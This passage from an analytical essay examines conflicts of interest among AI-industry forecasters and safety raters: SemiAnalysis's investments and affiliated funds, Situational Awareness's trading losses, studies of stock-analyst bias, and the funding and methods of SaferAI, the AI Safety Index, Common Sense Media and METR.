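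Patel responds by pointing to what he publishes. A few days after Huang's praise, Patel released a pessimistic note about Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips, and he told The Information that this showed flattery would not stop him from criticising the company. Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events because he published some of its planned announcements. He also criticised the MI300X chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. In less than a day, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, arranged a 90-minute meeting with him.

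These episodes are reasonable evidence that SemiAnalysis does not simply flatter its clients. It may now be so influential that a chipmaker gains more by arguing with Patel than by shutting him out. A less famous analyst would not have that protection. But one critical note cannot show how he handles smaller matters, such as which test to run first or how strongly to word a doubt.

SemiAnalysis depends to some extent on suppliers for the machines it tests in its chip benchmark. Nvidia, AMD and several cloud companies provided machines when it launched the benchmark in 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. The newest systems cost millions of dollars, and a supplier unhappy with its scores could decline to lend the next one. But SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code, so anyone with the same chips can repeat the tests, which makes a biased score harder to hide than a biased forecast.

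Patel's shareholdings are harder to assess. He owns shares in Thinking Machines Lab, the AI developer founded by Mira Murati, and SemiAnalysis has been advertising for analysts to cover new developers of this kind. He also owns shares in Enfabrica, a chip start-up. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed a deal worth more than $900 million under which it licensed Enfabrica's technology and hired some of its staff. Patel presumably gained from that deal, and Nvidia is the company he writes about most.

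The clearest overlap concerns Fluidstack, a cloud company that ClusterMAX rated Gold. Patel formed a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools investors' money for a single investment, to raise funds for Fluidstack. Responding to concerns about favouritism, Patel noted that Prime Intellect, another cloud company he has invested in, received only Bronze. Prime Intellect co-founder Vincent Weisser said he believed Patel could act independently of his financial interests.

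Prime Intellect's grade shows that a stake does not guarantee a high rating, but Fluidstack's rating could still have been affected, because a stake could raise a company from Silver to Gold, or from a lower rating to Bronze. Somebody who did not know about the investments would have to grade both companies again from the same test results to find out. The size of each stake also matters, because Patel has more reason to help a company in which he has more money. Weisser's opinion deserves some weight because he had a disappointing grade to complain about, but he also runs a company that Patel partly owns.

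In a lawsuit that also involves Fluidstack, a former employee alleges that Patel asked him to put internal information about the company into SemiAnalysis's research reports. He says he refused because he feared it might be illegal, and lost his job for refusing. Patel denies that this was the reason and, in a counterclaim, blames the employee's conduct at work. In April 2026 both cases were open, the allegation was unproven, and neither side would comment. According to Wallstreetcn, several clients telephoned SemiAnalysis to ask how it handled their information, and it planned to commission an outside report on its data handling to reassure them. Their worry is sensible whoever wins, because a company that knows its customers' chip orders and building plans could misuse them in a forecast that it sells to somebody else.

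### Funds linked to the research

In 2026 SemiAnalysis also became involved in funds that invest in the industry it covers. SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the SEC on 29 July, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). The fund claimed two exemptions that let private funds raise money from a limited number of investors, or from very wealthy ones, without following the rules for public funds.

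A month earlier, the fund manager Tema ETFs had launched two exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. DISK invests in memory chips, and LAZR invests in companies that use light to carry data between chips. Tema ETFs' *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)* presented both as products of a partnership with SemiAnalysis that the fund manager had earlier described as exclusive.

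In early June, SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturing problems would delay mass production of co-packaged optics, which builds optical connections into the same package as the chip, until 2028 or 2029. Optical companies' shares fell in Taiwan and the United States. Critics quoted in *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, accused SemiAnalysis of acting as both player and referee, because it had talked the sector down and then helped to launch the LAZR fund, which bought the sector's shares at the lower price.

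*Tema Launches DISK and LAZR ETFs to Capitalize on AI Infrastructure Growth* (Abboud, 2026) reports that the funds opened on 30 June. New funds take months to prepare, so SemiAnalysis almost certainly knew that LAZR was coming when it published the report, and readers would have wanted to know too. But little money was at stake. Pensions & Investments' *LAZR* (2026) listed an annual fee of 0.75% and assets of $8.93 million on 10 July. At that size, fees would come to about $67,000 a year, before Tema took its share. The fund also lost 14% in its first 12 days, so the launch was badly timed for anyone hoping to buy at the bottom. It seems more likely that SemiAnalysis believed its report and thought optics a good investment over a longer period. Those two views are compatible, but a research company that holds both should state them together.

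### The published policy

SemiAnalysis has rules against some of these problems. Its *Compliance Policies* restrict staff trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and in any others that feature prominently in a recent or planned article. The company monitors staff members' personal accounts and trains them in handling confidential information that could move a share price. A second version, titled *Compliance Polices* [sic], also requires staff to get approval before every trade.

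These are serious precautions against the most obvious abuse, in which an analyst buys shares just before praising them, but they do little about a stake that somebody already holds and does not trade. Neither version mentions fees from the companies under review, shares in start-ups, or the funds. SemiAnalysis is not a member of FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards. FINRA's members must disclose in a research report whether the analyst has a financial interest in the company and whether the firm has recently taken money from it. The policy does not commit SemiAnalysis to either disclosure, though an individual article could still include one.

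Under the policy, a qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before publication but does not review the newsletter. This is consistent with financial regulation, which concentrates on advice to investors. But the newsletter has by far the larger audience, and its readers are less able to check its claims.

SemiAnalysis adds that it gives no buy or sell ratings, valuations or target prices. This limits its responsibility for what clients do, but a forecast that a product will be two years late can still move a share price. The *Legal Notice* for its ClusterMAX ratings states that the companies' logos imply no affiliation or sponsorship. It also requires prior permission from anyone who wants to use the ratings to create or value a financial product, so SemiAnalysis evidently expects investors to find them useful for that.

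### What a paywall does

Analysts who are paid by subscribers do not depend on fees from the companies they rate, unless one of those companies is also a large client. Clients such as hedge funds, which risk money on the forecasts, will also notice an expensive mistake faster than casual readers of free research would, and they can cancel their subscriptions.

But clients also pay to know things before other people. Suppose a client fund owns $100 million of shares in optical companies, and a report on delays will lower their price by 10% once everyone has read it. If the fund sells first, it avoids a loss of $10 million, enough to pay for 20,000 newsletter subscriptions. Whoever buys the shares bears the loss instead. The advantage shrinks as more clients receive the report, because their trades move the price before slower clients can act. The analyst therefore has a commercial reason to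 sell the best information to a small group at a high price, and to tell the public later or not at all.

This is legal if the analyst worked out the information from lawful sources. It also benefits the public, because clients' trades make share prices more accurate. But it disadvantages people who need the forecast for something other than trading, such as an official planning the electricity supply for data centres.

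A paywall also hides mistakes from non-subscribers. An analyst with no skill who makes 40 yes-or-no predictions in a year will get about 20 right, and can quote those 20 in the free newsletter. Only clients see the other 20, so outsiders cannot work out the analyst's success rate. Publishing only the best results has the same effect as rating shopping, except that the forecaster selects them.

Finally, subscribers have little use for a forecast that everyone already believes. If the market expects a chip in 2027 and the analyst agrees, subscribers have nothing to trade on. The analyst earns more from a confident claim that the market is wrong, and bad news is as valuable as good because hedge funds can bet on prices falling. Client capture at SemiAnalysis would therefore probably look like too many surprising forecasts, stated with too much confidence, rather than steady optimism about AI.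 This is only a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has tested it on SemiAnalysis's reports. A good analyst would also disagree with the market often, because the job is to find the market's mistakes.

### Forecasters who trade on their forecasts

A forecaster can also skip the subscribers and bet on the forecast directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in 2024. It argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and that companies would build enormous data centres to get there. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that basis. (He also shares an office with SemiAnalysis, as does a researcher at Anthropic, according to Wallstreetcn. This is no evidence that anyone passes on secrets, but it shows how small the circle is.)

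The usual defence of such arrangements is that a stake rewards accuracy. This has some mathematical support. Suppose a contract costs *q* and pays $1 if an event happens, and a forecaster believes the probability is *p*, which is higher than *q*. To make their money grow as fast as possible over many such bets, they should stake this fraction of it each time:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 40 cents and the true probability is 60%, the best stake is one third of the bettor's money, which then grows by about 8% per bet on average. A forecaster who exaggerates the probability to 80% would stake two thirds and lose about 2% per bet on average. Bettors who keep fooling themselves like this go broke, but a pundit can exaggerate for years without penalty.

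The calculation gives forecasters a reason to hold accurate beliefs, but not to publish them. Someone who thinks the probability is 60% can bet based on that estimate and tell the public 80%. If the statement raises the price, they can sell at a profit before anyone learns the outcome. For a fund with $1 billion of chip shares, a forecast that lifts their price by 1% adds $10 million to the value of its holding. A stake therefore makes a forecaster more believable only if the public can see it and the forecaster cannot sell quickly after speaking. Large American funds must publish their main US-listed shareholdings every quarter, but they can wait up to 45 days after the quarter ends and leave out most of their bets on falling prices.

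Aschenbrenner's fund also shows that trading results can be very weak evidence about the forecast behind them. *The Situation Has Changed* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fund had returned 439% in six months, and treated this as proof of the essay's argument. Then, at the end of July 2026, the fund sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel after deep losses. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that the fund had managed well over $20 billion and had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets. Shares in the memory-chip, energy and cloud companies it owned had fallen sharply within a month, and its lenders wanted more cash.

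A forecaster who invests with borrowed money can be right about AI and still fail. A hypothetical fund has $10 billion of its investors' money and borrows another $10 billion to buy shares. If the shares fall by 30%, they are worth $14 billion. The fund still owes $10 billion, so its investors have lost 60% of their money. If its lender requires the fund's own money to cover at least 35% of the shares' value, the fund must sell about $2.6 billion of them at the low price, before it can find out whether its forecast for 2027 was right.

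The shares in Situational Awareness's portfolio rose on the day the sale became public. By late August, Citadel had resold most of what it bought, at a large profit according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). Within weeks, one investor was ruined and another profited from the same shares, which had no bearing on whether the essay's claims about AI were true. The 439% return was no better as evidence, since anyone who borrowed to buy AI shares at the right time would have done well, whatever they believed about 2027.

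Other investors had followed Aschenbrenner's trades closely. Such followers give a forecaster a further advantage, because when they copy a purchase they push up the price of what the forecaster already owns. They can also make the eventual fall in price worse if they all sell together.

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis bought a forecaster of this type, Citrini Research, an investment newsletter with about 260,000 subscribers. An earlier Citrini report, which imagined AI eliminating office jobs faster than the economy could adapt, had set off heavy selling of software shares. According to 董 in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, stayed on as its chief executive and reportedly planned to start a new fund, though he declined to comment on the plan.

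In October, van Geelen said in a podcast interview that he had sold much of his holding in chip companies and was betting against some of them. According to 龙, in *周期股总在“最便宜”时见顶*, he argued that technology companies no longer paid for data centres out of their own profits, so building would slow if investors lost confidence. If he is right, his pessimism could help to bring about the slowdown from which he would profit. But he disclosed his position, which is better than staying silent because listeners could allow for his interest. He was also still positive about Nvidia. The SemiAnalysis policy restricts staff trading in chip shares, but neither published version explains how it applies to Citrini.

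### What happened with stock analysts

Economists have studied these pressures in a longer-established group of forecasters, the analysts at banks and brokers who recommend shares. Before 2003, their employers gave clients the research almost free and recovered the cost elsewhere, partly by underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. A bank could lose a company's next underwriting job if its analyst criticised that company.

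Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the lead underwriters (the banks that had sold the shares) were first allowed to comment, their analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Prices had usually been falling before an underwriter's analyst recommended a share and rising before an unaffiliated analyst did, which suggests that some underwriters were trying to support their clients' prices.

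Investors saw part of the problem. Prices rose by 2.7% on an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% on anyone else's. But they did not discount enough, because the shares that underwriters recommended went on to do worse. Over two years from the first sale, the average difference in returns was more than 50 percentage points. (That period starts before the recommendations, so a reader who followed them would not have suffered the whole difference.)

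Michaely and Womack also looked at how the same banks' recommendations performed when another bank had underwritten the company. Those recommendations did better than the ones for the banks' own clients, so the underwriters' analysts did not lack skill. The analysts may still have sincerely overrated companies their banks had chosen to work with, and the study covers only two years of new companies, about which investors knew little. But someone who uses the recommendations loses as much money whether the bias is sincere or deliberate.

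SemiAnalysis does not underwrite shares, so this evidence mostly does not apply to it. The exception is Fluidstack, which Patel raised money for and SemiAnalysis rated. His role there was close to that of the banks in the study, and the study's results are a good reason for someone else to rate Fluidstack.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. They compared the accuracy and optimism of each analyst's earnings forecasts with those of other analysts covering the same companies, and recorded who moved to a more or less prestigious firm. Accurate analysts fared better in these moves, and among equally accurate analysts, so did those who were more optimistic than their colleagues. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts covering companies that their own firm had underwritten, and across the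 industry during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Hong and Kubik observed job moves rather than pay or hiring decisions, so optimistic analysts may have advanced for another reason, such as better relations with company managers. The study is still relevant to AI because it suggests that employers can get biased forecasts without asking for them, through their choice of whom to promote. It also suggests that accuracy matters least to analysts' careers during a boom, when the most people are relying on their forecasts. But brokers profited when clients bought shares, while many of SemiAnalysis's clients can also profit from bad news, so there is less reason to expect its staff to gain from optimism.

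After the boom ended, investigators led by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, found emails in which analysts privately ridiculed companies that they were recommending to the public. In April 2003, ten large investment banks settled with American regulators for about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the charges. About $875 million of this was penalties and repaid profits, $432.5 million paid for independent research that the banks had to offer their customers for five years, and $80 million went to investor education.

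The banks also had to separate research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and analysts could no longer help to win underwriting business. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after these and related rules, analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend it. But they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative to investors. The boom also ended and many firms changed their rating scales around the same time, so the rules may not fully explain these results.

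Independent research also had a mixed record. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) examined recommendations from February 1996 to June 2003. Shares that independent firms rated "buy" beat those that investment banks rated "buy" by almost 8 percentage points a year. For "hold" and "sell" recommendations, the banks did better by about 4.5 points. A likely reason is that bank analysts had so much to lose by criticising a company that they did so only when the evidence was strong. The independent firms had no underwriting business but were not necessarily funded by subscriptions, so the comparison is better evidence about removing a conflict of interest than about relying on subscribers.

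A less famous term of the 2003 settlement required the banks to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets, so that anyone could compare them with what happened. A similar rule would suit paywalled AI forecasts. SemiAnalysis could release each institutional report a year after its clients received it. By then the report would have lost most of its trading value, and outsiders could score its forecasts, including those never mentioned in the newsletter.

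## Public safety scorecards funded by donors: SaferAI, the AI Safety Index and Common Sense Media

Investors pay for SemiAnalysis's forecasts because they hope to profit from them. Few people would pay for a safety grade, so donors fund most of the public scorecards, and journalists and officials read them for free. But a donor may own shares in a company being graded, and a charity that grades companies may also campaign to regulate them.

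SaferAI, a French non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute, an American one, grade AI developers on safety. Common Sense Media, an American charity best known for reviewing films and apps for parents, rates the risks that AI products pose to children.

### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

SaferAI grades one type of document, the frontier safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework scores 0% on this criterion if it never mentions the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

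The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% |

Anthropic's lead depends on the weights. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other groups shared the rest equally. Equal weights are a reasonable default, though, and SaferAI publishes them along with its reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the ranking.

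SaferAI's own researchers score the companies and check each other's work. They score a company's promises, not how well it keeps them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could earn credit for committing to outside audits and then choose an auditor with too little independence.

The Emirati technology company G42 came third with 24%, and its governance score of 38% was second only to Anthropic's. A footnote discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but not whether G42 paid. SaferAI's help may simply have improved the framework. But credit rating agencies had a similar conflict when they advised issuers on securities they would later rate, and somebody else should have scored this framework.

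### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. Its summer edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including test results, whistleblower protection, military work and lobbying. The institute chose nine companies, based partly on their Arena leaderboard positions, and collected evidence about them until 3 June 2026.

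Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic's grades were:

| Domain | Letter | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
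| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These values average 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The institute evidently calculates with the exact averages and rounds down when it assigns letters. It also rounded down Anthropic's overall grade, giving it a C+ although 2.66 is much closer to a B−.

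Rounding can make a trivial change look important. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in the summer edition. That 0.03 drop lowered its scorecard grade from a C+ to a C, although the text of the summer report still gives it a C+.

The choice of domains has a larger effect. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Without it, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B−. An organisation that exists to reduce large-scale risks has good reason to include this domain, but somebody who thinks such AI is far away would leave it out and publish noticeably better grades from the same evidence.

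### What a company gains by answering the survey

The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The experts saw the answers alongside the public evidence, so a company could fill gaps in its record by replying.

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey. Another is whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so it grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign.

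The direct effect is small. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing. If an expert weighted the ten equally, each would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points, which would still have been enough to restore OpenAI's C+.

The indirect effect is harder to measure. Meta did not answer the winter survey but answered the summer one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI answered only the winter survey, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But answering the survey can't explain all of these changes, since Z.ai answered both times and still fell from 1.12 to 0.88, and xAI had meanwhile faced a scandal over its chatbot Grok producing sexual images of children. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, which favors companies that say more about themselves.

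### A donor who invested in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the largest individual donors to AI safety. He gave away about $51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. In 2021, he also led Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round that raised $124 million. He has said he invests in AI companies mainly to "have a voice of concern from the inside".

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, names Tallinn as SaferAI's primary funder and says he is a board observer at Anthropic. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, though its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The AI Safety Index's sections on methods and limitations do not mention donors' investments.

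The essay also claims that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has given input on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. If the first claim is true, an employee of a rated company has had some influence over how SaferAI rates it. But the essay does not name the researcher, and it contains a careless error elsewhere, describing $37.8 billion as roughly seven times $336 million when it is more than 100 times as much. Both claims should count as unconfirmed until SaferAI or Anthropic addresses them.

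Tallinn's investment gives him a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation. If he held shares worth $1 billion, and a good safety grade raised their price by 0.1%, he would gain $1 million. One scorecard probably has a smaller effect, and there is no evidence that he has asked for a better grade.

A donor can influence ratings without asking for anything, by choosing which raters to fund. Someone who invested in Anthropic partly out of concern about safety may prefer raters who share his idea of what a responsible developer does. Such a rater could sincerely give Anthropic higher marks than a rater with different views would, and neither the donor nor the rater's staff would notice a bias.

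More donors may soon have this conflict. The same essay reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which it estimates could come to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients. A safety charity that grades Anthropic could reasonably hope for some of that money, and the amount available would depend on Anthropic's share price.

### What SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic show

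SaferAI first rated companies out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced the ratings, reserved "strong" for grades above 4. Anthropic's rating began at 2.2, fell to 1.9, and then fell to 34%, equivalent to 1.7. (*Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but its figures show only two.)

The repeated downgrades are some evidence that SaferAI was not trying to please Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. They also show that his money did not stop SaferAI from publishing specific criticism, which a tightly controlled rater would have withheld.

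But the last fall may partly reflect a change of method. SaferAI's 2024 ratings used everything a company had published, including research papers. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new edition, SaferAI was grading only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that the old approach could favour large companies that publish a lot. Anthropic is one of them, so it probably lost more than most from the change. Google DeepMind, which also publishes a lot of research, was downgraded too.

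A low score is also weak evidence against favouritism when every company gets one. The median in SaferAI's December paper was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest score, though still a poor one. Customers and job applicants who compare developers will mostly notice who came first, so a rater who wanted to help Anthropic could mark every company harshly and still rank it first. Nothing suggests that SaferAI did this, but the downgrades alone can't rule it out.

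The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranks Anthropic first, but the two ratings are not independent. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's safety frameworks domain, although the institute's experts did the grading. Raters who share evidence can make the same mistakes, as credit rating agencies did when they used similar models. The two ratings do sometimes differ. For example, SaferAI scored Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's, while the index rated Google DeepMind's higher.

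A better check would be to have people with no ties to Anthropic score a sample of the frameworks on SaferAI's criteria, with the company names removed. They would easily recognise some companies, but SaferAI's written reasons would make any disagreement with its scores easy to trace.

### When the rater also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute has an interest that could bias it in the opposite direction. It wants governments to restrict the most powerful AI, and a report in which the highest-graded company gets a C+ helps to make that case. The institute's two-page summary describes "creating reputational pressure" as part of the index's purpose. Its chair, Max Tegmark, used the summer edition to warn that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

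Campaigning gives a rater a reason to lower every company's grade, but that would not cancel out a bias from Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, which is a reason to keep Anthropic ahead of the others. Both could affect the same scorecard. The result would be low grades overall, with Anthropic ahead, much like the scorecard the institute published.

Its main safeguard is the outside panel. The experts are unpaid, the companies do not choose them, and the institute says it selected them partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest". The institute also publishes the evidence the experts saw and the companies' survey answers, so outsiders can check whether it left out something favourable to a company.

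But the Future of Life Institute chooses the experts and the indicators, and writes the summary that most people read. Axios noted that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the institute's website. These experts may have no financial conflict, but a public commitment to a cause can also bias judgement. Most people who know enough to grade the companies have formed an opinion about them, so a panel without any such commitments would be hard to assemble. The institute could still have included an expert who thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

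The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This protects the experts from pressure, but it hides how far they disagree. If six experts give a company a C and the seventh gives it an F, the average is 1.71, a C−. Readers cannot distinguish this panel from one that unanimously gave a C−. Publishing the grades without names would solve most of the problem.

The summer grades do not look like the work of a panel determined to fail everyone. One expert complained that Anthropic's retreat from an earlier promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−. Its overall score has hardly moved in three editions, from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. (Two of the eight winter experts had left and one had joined, so some changes may reflect who was grading.)

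The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also failed on governance and safety frameworks, and a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblower policy. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among the companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so.

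### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI for almost as long as it has rated AI. It announced its AI ratings in September 2023 and named OpenAI among the first companies to take part (Common Sense Media, 2023). In January 2024 the two began a partnership to write guidelines and teaching materials. They also planned to select "family-friendly" versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store (*Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, THE Journal, 2024). Common Sense's ratings were to guide the selection, so they would help OpenAI promote its products to parents.

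Before OpenAI partnered with Common Sense Media, ChatGPT had three stars and a privacy score of 48%, according to Sumability's *OpenAI and Common Sense Partner to Make AI More Family-Friendly*. On 23 October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" and found that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, posed unacceptable risks to teenagers. It gave ChatGPT credit for new parental controls but advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice.

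These grades cannot show whether Common Sense became stricter or more lenient, because star ratings and risk levels are not comparable and ChatGPT had changed a great deal between assessments. But after almost two years, the partnership had clearly not secured OpenAI a good rating.

OpenAI and Common Sense were also political opponents at the time. Common Sense had co-sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which OpenAI's lobbyists fought and the governor vetoed that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each then planned its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

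On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense merged their two California ballot measures. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the joint version would have required chatbot developers to estimate users' ages and banned advertising targeted at children. According to an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website, Common Sense gave up a clause that would have let families sue AI companies over harm from chatbots. The Gentle Light, a news summary site, cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the campaign. Neither source is strong, so the concession and the sum are both uncertain.

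Other child safety groups objected that the measure offered too little protection, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The campaign later put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. At least two groups left the resulting coalition after learning of OpenAI's financial role, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

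Common Sense was now relying on OpenAI's support for a law it wanted while also rating OpenAI's products. If OpenAI did pay, it paid for the campaign and not for a rating. Even so, campaigning jointly with a developer gives a rater a reason to be lenient, or at least to hold back an embarrassing result until after the vote. The Future of Life Institute's campaigns, by contrast, give it a reason to grade harshly.

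By May 2026, Common Sense had also started the Youth AI Safety Institute, which CNN reported has an annual budget of $20 million. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Several wealthy investors and the Walton Family Foundation also contribute.

Common Sense Media discloses the conflict on the new institute's website: "Some of our funders make AI products that we test." FrontierMath's first readers got no such notice about OpenAI's funding. The site also promises complete editorial independence over published results, but a funder could still decline to renew its grant after a bad rating. The launch announcement names the funders but not the amounts they give, so outsiders cannot tell how much the institute would lose if one left. Common Sense could probably survive the loss of a donor better than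 most charities. Only half of its funding comes from philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*.

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* listed the ratings alongside the funders. Anthropic's Claude was rated "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 and a version of Google's Gemini for schools "high risk", and Grok "unacceptable". Anthropic is a funder and Grok's maker is not listed as one, but four products are far too few to reveal a pattern, and there are obvious reasons to rate Grok badly. ChatGPT's rating also dates from before the new institute opened, so it can't show the effect of the OpenAI Foundation's money. The next rating of ChatGPT will be better evidence, especially if Common Sense publishes the test conversations and lets others repeat them.

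## Evaluators who take no fees: METR and the AI Evaluator Forum

Common Sense Media takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, but METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, does not. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon without charging them. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about whether they could lose control of those systems. It still relies on developers for models, documents and interviews, and some of its staff are close to the developers' employees.

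### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It can afford to turn such donations down because it has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

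Developers give METR free use of their models, for which they normally charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. METR describes its free tokens as significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main thing developers sell, so accepting them is not very different from accepting cash.

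An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and paying for the tokens would not make the test more impartial. But free tokens for METR's other research and engineering save it money it would otherwise have to raise. METR could pay the normal price for that work and publish the value of the free tokens it uses in assessments.

Some evaluators think refusing fees is the wrong goal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in established industries do. If nobody charged, the field could grow only as large as philanthropists were willing to fund.

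### How access creates pressure

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may make small concessions to keep it. Suppose the evaluator drafts a report that criticises the developer's safeguards. The developer reads the draft before publication and asks for softer wording wherever the evidence is open to interpretation. The evaluator knows that the developer will decide whether it can test the next model. It can easily persuade itself, perhaps correctly, that another year of access matters more than a few adjectives.

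A harsh report can be costly even for an evaluator that charges no fees. If losing access to one developer would cost the evaluator $2 million worth of research, and a harsh report raises the chance of this by 10 percentage points, the report has an expected cost of $200,000. If the report also makes four other developers, whose access is worth the same amount, each 5 percentage points less likely to cooperate, that adds another $400,000.

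Developers also need evaluators, which gives METR some bargaining power. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Expelling METR after a bad review would be embarrassing, but Anthropic could quietly choose another evaluator next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several other organisations.

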